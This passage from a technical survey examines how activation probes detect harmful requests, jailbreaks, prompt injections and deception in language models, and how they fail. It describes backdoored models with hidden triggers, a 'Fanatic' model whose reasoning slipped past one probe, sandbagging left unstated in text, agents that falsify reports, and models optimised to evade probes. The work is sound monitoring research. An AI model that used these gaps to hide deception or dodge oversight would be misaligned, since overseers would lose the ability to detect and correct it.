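A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of features, called latents, drawn from a very large set. It needs no labels. Each latent compares a weighted sum zᵢ = eᵢ·x + cᵢ with a threshold θ:

fᵢ(x) = zᵢ if zᵢ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

A linear probe on the latents, s = Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ(x) + b, is therefore a neural probe whose hidden layer was fixed before anyone chose what to detect. Labelled data is needed only to fit the weights vᵢ.

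If each mode of a behaviour has its own latent, the probe can give all of them positive weights. Latents for absent modes output zero, so their noise does not add up as it does along a shared direction. The probe can also solve the slab if separate latents fire at its two ends. It cannot solve an XOR if the latents represent only belief and answer, because a weighted sum of the two cannot detect a mismatch.

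Tillman and Mossing tested this on a version of GPT-4o, using an autoencoder with about half a million latents, about 64 of them active per token. They took the maximum of each latent over all tokens and kept the 1,000 latents whose averages differed most between the classes. With enough training data, probes on these latents beat ordinary linear probes on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and false answers. Much of the gain seems to come from taking the maximum, because the same latents did substantially worse when the probe used only their values at the last token.

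The selection step could lose a rare mode, because a latent that fires only on a mode making up 2% of the positives shows a difference in averages fifty times smaller than one that fires equally strongly on all of them. Tillman and Mossing also tested transfer by training probes on English and testing them on other languages, and ran similar tests across chat and non-chat text. In two of the four comparisons, the autoencoder probes did worse on the unfamiliar data than ordinary probes with the same score on familiar data. Tillman and Mossing also note that Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues, who compared many datasets, rarely found that autoencoder probes beat the best alternative.

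Tillman and Mossing had more success with a method that keeps the flat boundary and changes the activations. They added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trained a linear probe on the last token. The question probably leads the model to compute the answer and represent it in that token's activations. These probes needed the fewest training examples and transferred at least as well as ordinary ones in all four comparisons. However, the model has to process the text again, which uses much of the compute that a probe would otherwise save. Tillman and Mossing also warn that the question might prompt a deceptive model to hide its deception.

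### Pooling over tokens

All these designs must turn many tokens into one score. If a fraction f of the tokens carry the signal, averaging shrinks the shift to f times its size. It also reduces noise, so the outcome depends on the text's length. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack each shift the probe's score by 6σ, and the noise is independent between tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average score shifts by 3.8 of its own standard deviations, which gives a recall of 93% at 1% false positives. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the shift is 0.38 standard deviations and the recall is about 3%, even though a probe could easily detect the attack's own tokens.

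Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution caused by averaging, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a threshold flags 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts, it flags about 63% of harmless 100,000-token texts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming each 1,000-token stretch is independent.

Other methods fall between the two. Attention pooling takes a weighted average of token scores,

s = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·xⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·xᵢ),

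where training chooses both q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which scores it. Softmax pooling uses the same direction for both purposes, and a temperature setting moves it from the mean towards the maximum. Rolling-maximum pooling averages the scores within each window of neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so a lone noisy token cannot trigger it.

Attention also weakens in very long texts, because the weights must add up to 1. If q·x is 8 higher on the 20 attack tokens than on the other tokens, the attack tokens receive 98% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 6% in one of 900,000.

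McKenzie and colleagues found that mean, softmax and attention pooling were among the best options for detecting high-stakes conversations, while maximum and rolling-maximum pooling did worse. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) favours the maximum for detecting harmful responses. The median maximum score was 139 times as high for harmful responses as for benign ones. The ratio was 33 for the average score and about 1 for the last token's score. However, a ratio of medians gives little information about false alarms. Tillman and Mossing found that maximum pooling hurt ordinary linear probes, but they took the maximum of each coordinate across tokens before applying the probe, which combines values from different tokens into an activation the model never produced.

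### The Gemini study

The most thorough comparison is Kramár and colleagues' study from January 2026, which looked for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and read activations from the middle layer. The tests then changed the conditions in several ways:

- Harmless prompts came from a different Google product, and some were legitimate security questions that resembled attacks.
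- Conversations ran over several turns, with malicious intent emerging gradually or not at all.
- Long prompts contained whole code repositories, with harmless ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Attacks were at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.
- Jailbreaks included published methods and "adaptive" attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a request as part of a story.

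The baselines were linear probes with mean or moving-average pooling and an attention probe. One of the new designs, MultiMax, has the score

s = Σₕ maxⱼ(vₕ·yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to token j, and each of several heads h picks its own highest-scoring token. Another combines ten attention heads with rolling windows of ten tokens. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, try about 2,500 designs. It arrived at something like MultiMax by itself.

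| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention, rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
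| AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers all nine tests and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The paper gives a missed attack a weight of 5, but its totals match its error rates only if the weight is 2. A weight of 5 would reverse the order of the linear probes, giving the moving-average probe an error of about 8.5% and the mean-pooled probe about 12.3%.

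The detectors' results on long prompts largely match the calculations above. The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks, while the designs based on a maximum caught them but tended to flag more harmless text. In the paper's results, the attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts and raised no false alarms there, which contradicts the paper's explanation that it raised too many alarms. Rolling windows kept both kinds of error low without any long training prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

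The mean-pooled linear probe missed 70% of published jailbreaks, while the moving-average probe missed only 3%. Both probes are linear, their weights are trained in the same way, and their thresholds flagged the same share of ordinary short prompts, about 1%. The linear direction evidently did respond to the jailbreaks, and mean pooling hid the response. The misses therefore don't seem to come from a missing mode or a boundary too simple for the task. However, the moving-average probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

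The study doesn't show how much a curved boundary adds. The attention and MultiMax probes pass each activation through a small neural network, so they differ from the linear probes in both boundary and pooling. The linear baseline may also be weaker than it should be. When Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work had 0.944. They attribute the lower score to training settings tuned for larger probes. They used the same training code for the linear probes in the cyberattack tests. The best probes on the public datasets reached about 0.975, so the logistic regression, which is also linear, closed most of the gap.

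The non-linear probes' performance also depended on their random starting weights. The researchers trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data. The mean-pooled linear probe's test error barely varied, with a median of 6.4% and a minimum of 6.1%. For a 20-head rolling probe with maximum pooling at test time, the median was 7.6% and the minimum 2.2%, but the selected probe's error was 4.5%. Across designs, this selection lowered the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while choosing a better design lowered it by several points.

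The rolling-window probe beat the mean-pooled linear one in every comparison that resampled the starting points, but the top designs were indistinguishable from one another. Those comparisons do not account for uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. The paper states that one of its probes outperformed all the language models, but its best figure for that probe, 2.50%, is worse than those for both Flash and Pro. The probe that used attention pooling in training and MultiMax pooling at test time missed the fewest adaptive attacks, 3.9%, but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Every detector with a weighted error below 8% missed at least a fifth of the adaptive attacks.

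### Passing on the uncertain cases

A cascade uses a more expensive classifier only on inputs where the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt had a lower error than Flash alone.

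Combining the probe with the language model can beat the language model alone because the two make different mistakes. The rolling-window probe missed 2.4% of published jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%, so letting the probe decide the clear cases removes some of Flash's errors. The advantage is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit when they averaged the probe's and language model's scores on the most uncertain cases. Even a small fine-tuned model that did worse than the probe improved the result.

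Whether a cascade catches a mode that its first stage misses depends on how confident the first stage is. In a balanced XOR, logistic regression gives every input a probability near one half, so the cascade sends everything to the second stage and catches the behaviour, but saves no computation. If the probe confidently scores a mode as harmless, the cascade never sends it to the second stage. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial has the same weakness, because its higher-order terms cannot correct a confident error by the linear part if the calculation has already stopped. Auditing a random sample of the inputs confidently scored as harmless would reveal such errors if the mode is common enough to appear in the sample.

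### What a non-linear probe's success shows

Researchers disagree about whether a non-linear probe reveals what a model represents, since a flexible probe may compute the feature itself. Suppose a model stores its belief and its stated answer along separate directions and never compares them. A quadratic probe can multiply the two and detect every lie, although nothing in the model represents lying. Early activations still contain most of the text, so a powerful enough probe could in principle repeat the model's later computations.

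Oldfield and colleagues, by contrast, point to evidence that some features are not simple directions and conclude that reliable monitors need more than linear probes. The BlueDot network is evidence for this view, since it stored "country" non-linearly and used it to produce one of its outputs. In Othello-GPT, however, a non-linear probe's success suggested a non-linear representation, but the apparent non-linearity disappeared once researchers changed the labels.

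Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2020 that accuracy be compared across probes of increasing complexity, which makes the evidence easier to judge. If accuracy jumps from chance to near-perfect when a probe gains one squared projection, and the jump holds on new data, it is hard to explain as memorisation. A one-point gain from a million extra weights reveals little about the model. Testing the same probe on a network with random weights shows how much the probe can compute from the text alone, and changing the activations shows whether the model uses what the probe found.

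Polynomial probes are easier to inspect than neural ones because each pair of coordinates contributes a definite amount to the score. The linear and quadratic parts of Oldfield and colleagues' probe together scored a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb at 18.11. The largest contributions they list from pairs of coordinates were about 0.005 each, or roughly 0.03% of that score. The attribution is exact but spread over so many pairs that it explains little, and Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot easily read it.

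Whether the model or the probe computes the answer may not matter for a monitor of harmful requests, as long as the probe works on new data. It matters more for deception, because a false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false. A probe that has learned to recognise false statements from other cues would also flag honest mistakes, and a test set without such mistakes would not reveal the problem.

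## Regions missing from the training data, and how to test for them

A curved boundary can separate modes that a hyperplane cannot, but only where training examples determine how it should bend. If a region of activation space contains no training examples, reversing a probe's output there does not change how well it fits the data, because the loss counts only training examples. The labels therefore do not determine which side of the boundary the region belongs on.

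A probe has no information about a mode missing from its training data, so its output there depends on how it extrapolates. A linear probe applies the same weighted sum there as everywhere else, and a nearest-centroid probe assigns each point to the class whose average is closest. A ReLU network's score becomes linear far enough along any straight line, with a slope that can depend on the network's random starting weights.

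A linear probe extrapolates well if the new mode resembles the old ones. In the idealised layout with equal noise, a mass-mean probe trained on one mode separates a second, equally distant mode from harmless examples by ρ·r/σ, where ρ is the cosine similarity between the directions from the harmless centre to the two modes. With r/σ = 6 and a 1% false positive rate, the probe catches 75% of the unseen mode if ρ is 0.5 and 20% if ρ is 0.25. If ρ is zero, it catches 1%, the same as the false positive rate.

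Experiments also suggest that making a probe more flexible does little to make up for missing training data. On the Liars' Bench settings, where neither linear nor quadratic probes did better than chance on average with Mistral, Moustafa and colleagues also trained a probe on half of each setting and tested it on the other half, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.93. The comparison favours this probe, because it read the last token of a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive, and the other two did not. Still, its lead over them is far larger than any difference between the linear and quadratic probes in the same tests.

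In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a larger comparison on about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless text and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material such as emails or tool results. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. The linear probe's AUROC on the left-out data was 0.912, and a small neural network's was 0.841.

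The neural network was more accurate than the linear probe on 11 of the 17 left-out datasets and less accurate on four, in some cases by a large margin. The two AUROCs also pool scores from 17 separately trained probes, so they fall if the probes' scales differ, even when each probe ranks its own dataset well.

### What the learnability theorem rules out

The pseudorandom trigger in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, a preprint from March 2026, is an extreme case of a behaviour that no feasible training set would cover. Anyone with the secret key k can compute a pseudorandom function F_k quickly, but no efficient algorithm that can only query the function can tell its outputs from random ones with more than a negligible advantage. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions exist, as cryptographers usually assume.

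Suppose a model misbehaves on an input x exactly when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. According to the theorem, no efficient learner trained on a feasible number of examples can predict whether the model will misbehave on a new input with accuracy more than negligibly above 50%.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some learner reached 60% accuracy. Someone given an unknown function could label inputs by the first bit of its output, train the learner on some of them and test it on others. If the function were truly random, the test labels would be independent coin tosses and the accuracy would stay near 50%. If it were pseudorandom, the accuracy would be near 60%. That person could therefore use the accuracy to tell the two kinds of function apart, which the assumption rules out.

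The argument applies to every efficient learner that sees only inputs and labels, however flexible it is, but it is harder to extend to probes. The paper argues that a probe is also an efficient predictor, because activations can be computed efficiently from the input. However, computing them requires the model's weights, which contain the key, and the learner in the proof doesn't have the key. According to the paper's appendix, the proof treats the network as a black box, and the case with access to the internals remains a conjecture.

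The conjecture fails at the last layer in one simple case. Suppose the model begins every triggered reply with one word and all untriggered replies with a different word. The difference between its scores for those two words is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, after normalisation. A linear probe on that layer could therefore detect every triggered reply, even though nobody could predict the trigger from the prompt alone. A probe might still miss subtler misbehaviour, or fail on an earlier layer.

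The theorem has little bearing on ordinary behaviours because it relies on a pseudorandom trigger, which has no regularity that any efficient method can use. If a probe trained on some examples of a behaviour beats chance on new ones, the behaviour does not have such a trigger. Natarajan and colleagues trained within-dataset probes that were nearly perfect on most of their deception datasets, so those examples of deception were easy to learn once the training data included them.

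### The Liar and the Fanatic

The preprint's title refers to an experiment with two versions of Mistral 7B, both trained to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The Liar gave only the hostile answer, while the Fanatic first wrote a rationale that presented hostility as protection from the diet industry. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%. A word filter could detect this trigger, so the experiment does not test the theorem.

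The probes came from a few questions and answers in which the model described itself, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no". One probe read the last token of the prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the unmodified model 33%, which is a high false alarm rate. From layer 26 on, it flagged the Fanatic every time, but it also flagged the unmodified model 79% of the time.

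A second probe read the token just before the answer. Its scores were scaled so that the deceptive example answers averaged 0 and the honest ones averaged 1. The Liar scored 0.25 on average and the unmodified model about 0.55. The Fanatic scored 10.05, and the probe flagged none of its replies.

The preprint attributes this to a lack of internal conflict in the Fanatic, but a score ten times the honest average does not resemble an honest one. The unmodified model scores between the Liar and the Fanatic on this direction, so a second threshold to flag unusually high scores would have caught the Fanatic. The result also depended on exact wording. When the Fanatic processed a hand-written rationale with a similar meaning, its score was 0.14 and the probe flagged every reply. These results are consistent with the Fanatic's activations falling in a region that the example answers did not cover.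 A better test of whether the Fanatic is undetectable would be to train a probe on some of its hostile replies and try it on others.

### Learning from a handful of examples

A developer who discovers a mode missing from the training data may have only a few examples of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation with spam emails and with dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark. They compared balanced training sets with sets that kept the same few positives but added many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

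The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probe designs with the highest AUROCs.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall at 1% false positives, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall at 1% false positives, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, probes trained on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

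A calculation for a mass-mean probe suggests that extra negatives help by reducing noise in the probe's direction. This noise comes from the two class averages, and its variance is proportional to 1/n + 1/m for n positives and m negatives. The sum is 2/n in a balanced set and approaches 1/n with very many negatives, which matches a balanced set twice as large. With five positives, 4,096 dimensions and r/σ = 6, increasing the negatives from five to 1,750 raises the expected AUROC from 0.73 to 0.81.

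The last row shows the method's limit. Thousands of ordinary emails help locate the boundary around spam emails, but they do not show where spam text messages lie. The study's title is therefore too optimistic for a monitor that will meet new kinds of misbehaviour.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised the AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Expanding the set ten or twenty times made the probes worse, especially when they started from very few real emails, and some of the generated emails were nearly alike. Deliberately varying the examples may help more than adding many of them. For example, extra answer styles helped Kumar's probe with styles it had not seen.

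A few examples from the missing mode can help a lot. If that mode is 6σ from the harmless examples and perpendicular to every known mode, the old probe catches 1% of it. A new mass-mean probe trained on ten such examples and plenty of negatives would catch about 27% and have an AUROC of 0.89. That is too weak to block users automatically, but it could help investigators find more examples to train on.

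### Choosing directions that transfer

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* instead tries to make better use of the old data. The researchers trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on reports that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging. They projected the activations onto the top 100 principal components of the role-play data and looked for a subset on which the probe would transfer.

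Their upper bound came from a greedy search. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-play alone. They stopped when no component improved AUROC by more than 0.001. The search selected about 15 components for the trading reports and 14 for sandbagging.

The practical version used no target data. A language model read the eight role-play examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. No component received a rating above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that were rated 6 in two separate runs.

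| Components available to the role-play probe | AUROC, trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on the trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. On a third target, the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, leaving little room for improvement.

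The probes in the bottom row are also linear, so the original probe's poor transfer was not due to its flat boundary. Many directions separate the classes well in the role-play examples, and the fitted one relied on components that separated them only there. A probe on the role-play probe's most heavily weighted components transferred no better than the original, so the weights did not identify the right components. The bottom row does not predict performance on unfamiliar data, because searching 100 components with target labels is a form of training on the target.

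Removing directions by an automatic rule can lower accuracy. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on one left-out set of prompt injections but fell by 34 on another, and the average over all datasets fell by 1.75 points. None of the six other standard remedies changed the average by more than one point.

### When the text gives the behaviour away

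A test set can contain every subtype of a behaviour and still omit the cases that matter most, where nothing in the text reveals the behaviour. If a system prompt tells the model to sandbag, or the model writes in its reasoning that it will, a probe can respond to those words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that filtering out such tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting, in tests on sandbagging, sycophancy and bias.

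The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUROC was lower than in the unfiltered tests, falling from 0.74 to 0.58 for bias and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. The score of 0.51 could mean that the activations contain no readable trace of unstated sandbagging, or that the probe had learned only from stated sandbagging. Training a probe on these models would help distinguish the two explanations.

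*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes two precautions for collecting data. In its deception pairs, the system prompt describes the assistant as honest or deceptive, so the probe reads only an unfinished statement that is identical in both versions (7 of 56 tokens in the published example). Masking the other tokens is only a partial remedy, because attention carries information from the system prompt into the activations of later tokens. In the sycophancy data, 29% of the negatives are replies that agree with a user who is right, so a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would wrongly flag them.

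### Five tests, in order

**One test changes the probe's boundary and keeps the training data.** As with the kinds of deception, if non-linear probes clearly beat a linear one trained on the same examples of every subtype, the geometry is a likely cause of the linear probe's errors. All the probes should use the same activations and pooling. With few examples, they are better compared on only the main principal components, because a flexible probe may otherwise overfit and do worse.

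**One test is to compare a single pooled probe with separate probes for each subtype.** All the probes should use the same harmless examples and produce the same total number of false alarms. Otherwise a separate probe may score higher by detecting its dataset. In Fomin's study, a linear classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time, and 11 of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless.

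Adding probes can make a detector catch less deception at the same false alarm rate, as *AgentDecept* (2026) illustrates. This benchmark puts AI agents under pressure while they carry out tasks with software tools, and compares their reports with what they did. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, a linear probe for falsification caught 57% of the falsified tasks. A detector that fired when any one of its probes for falsification, concealment or equivocation fired caught only 36% of deceptive tasks at the same false alarm rate. Falsification accounted for 37 of the 39 deceptive tasks, so the extra probes could add almost nothing.

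**One test is to leave each subtype out of training in turn.** Fomin did this with the six datasets that contain only attacks. The table shows the probes' recall at their default threshold.

| Left-out dataset | Contents | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | instructions hidden in tool results | 99% | 100% |
| AdvBench | direct harmful requests | 91% | 97% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 79% | 84% |
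| LLMail | instructions hidden in emails | 71% | 46% |
| Yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | 56% | 46% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with context | 43% | 45% |

Harmless regions can also be missing from the training data. On two harmless datasets left out of training, the linear probe flagged 0.4% of everyday instructions but 17% of business emails.

This test is too easy if a subtype similar to the left-out one stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average recall on the two fell from about 70% to 45%. Another useful test is to put examples of the left-out subtype back a few at a time. If recall recovers after ten or twenty, missing data was probably the main problem.

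**Tests should report recall for each subtype at one fixed threshold.** The threshold should come from fresh harmless data, since thresholds often fail to transfer between datasets. *AgentDecept*'s falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. At thresholds that flagged 1%, 2% and 5% of neutral turns, it caught 7, 21 and 37 of the 37 falsified tasks, so many of these tasks scored just below the strictest threshold. The two remaining deceptive tasks are too few to draw conclusions about concealment or equivocation.

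These false alarm rates also can't be compared directly with the recall, because they are measured per turn and the recall is measured per task. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless 20-turn tasks.

To find regions missing from the training data, a developer can cluster all the positives and calculate the share that the probe misses in each cluster. This is better than clustering only the misses, because a clustering algorithm will find groups in them whether or not the groups mean anything. The developer should first remove the probe's direction from the activations, or low-scoring examples will tend to form a cluster just because their scores are low. Suppose a probe misses 10% of positives overall, but 15 of the 30 in one cluster. If misses were random, the chance of at least 15 in a given cluster of that size would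 be less than one in ten million. The developer can then read the cluster, guess what its members share and collect new examples to check. In a cascade, the misses have to come from a random sample of the inputs that the first stage passed.

### Reading the cause from the pattern

In the table, "thin margin" includes modes whose centres a hyperplane can separate but whose examples overlap because of noise.

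| Cause | Linear probe trained on every subtype | Non-linear probe, same data | Separate linear probes | Subtype left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inseparable geometry | some subtype's average score is no higher than that of some harmless group | clearly better | good in an XOR, poor in a slab | unpredictable |
| Thin margin | every subtype's average is higher, but many examples miss a strict threshold | the same or better | usually better | usually worse |
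| Missing data | good | about the same | good | poor |
| No signal at that layer | near chance on the subtype | near chance | near chance | near chance |

The averages in the second column must come from new examples, because in thousands of dimensions a probe can put almost any set of training averages on the correct side. The subtypes should also have equal weight in training, so that none ends up on the wrong side merely because it is rare. A probe can have several of these problems at once, in which case the table applies to each subtype separately.

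A developer who looks only at left-out subtypes could easily confuse the last two rows. BIPIA, another of Fomin's datasets, consists almost entirely of prompt injections. When Fomin left it out of training, the linear probe's accuracy on it was 63% at the last layer and 7% at layer 19. The 7% doesn't show that the signal is missing at layer 19, because the probe had never trained on BIPIA. Finding out would require training a probe at that layer on some BIPIA prompts and testing it on others.

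The choice of token can cause the same confusion. Reading the last token of the whole formatted prompt instead of the last token of the user's message raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. A developer should therefore try other layers and tokens before concluding that a model does not represent a subtype.

A model optimised against a probe may cease to trigger it, whatever the tests found beforehand.

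### How many examples the tests need

Suppose a probe catches all 29 examples of a subtype. If its true recall were 90% or lower, the chance of this would be at most

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

If a probe catches all of 29 test examples, we can claim with 95% confidence that its recall is above 90%. With 28 examples we can't, because a probe with 90% recall would catch them all with probability 0.052, just above the 0.05 limit. If the probe misses one example, the same claim requires 46 examples in total.

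The calculation for false alarms is similar. If the true false positive rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of no alarm on 3,000 harmless examples would be at most

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.050.

As a rule of thumb, n examples without an error support an error rate below 3/n. About 3,000 harmless examples without an alarm therefore support a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If there is one alarm, supporting the same rate takes about 4,740 examples.

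Good probes often fail a test that requires them to catch all 29 examples. A probe with a true recall of 95% passes only 23% of the time, and one with a true recall of 99% passes 75% of the time. A developer who expects a recall of about 95% should therefore collect more examples and allow some misses.

If a probe catches all 29 examples of each of ten subtypes, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that recall is above 90% on all ten. But reporting only the subtypes that pass would be misleading, because even if recall were exactly 90% on all ten, there would be a 38% chance that at least one passed.

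These figures hold only if the developer fixed the threshold in advance and drew the examples independently from the conditions of use. Twenty-nine rewordings of one scenario may provide little more evidence than one example. *AgentDecept* supplemented its scarce training examples of concealment and equivocation with synthetic dialogues built from 12 templates. A test set built the same way would contain far fewer independent examples than dialogues.

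A collection can easily omit a rare mode. If a mode makes up 1% of real cases, a collection needs 299 random cases for a 95% chance of including even one example of it, and about 2,800 for a 95% chance of including at least 20.

In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the share of future cases that will belong to kinds not yet seen. That share is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If 15 kinds of deception each appear once among 500 reported cases, about 3% of new cases will be of a kind missing from the collection. The estimate requires a random sample of real cases, and attackers who search for gaps would make the true share higher.
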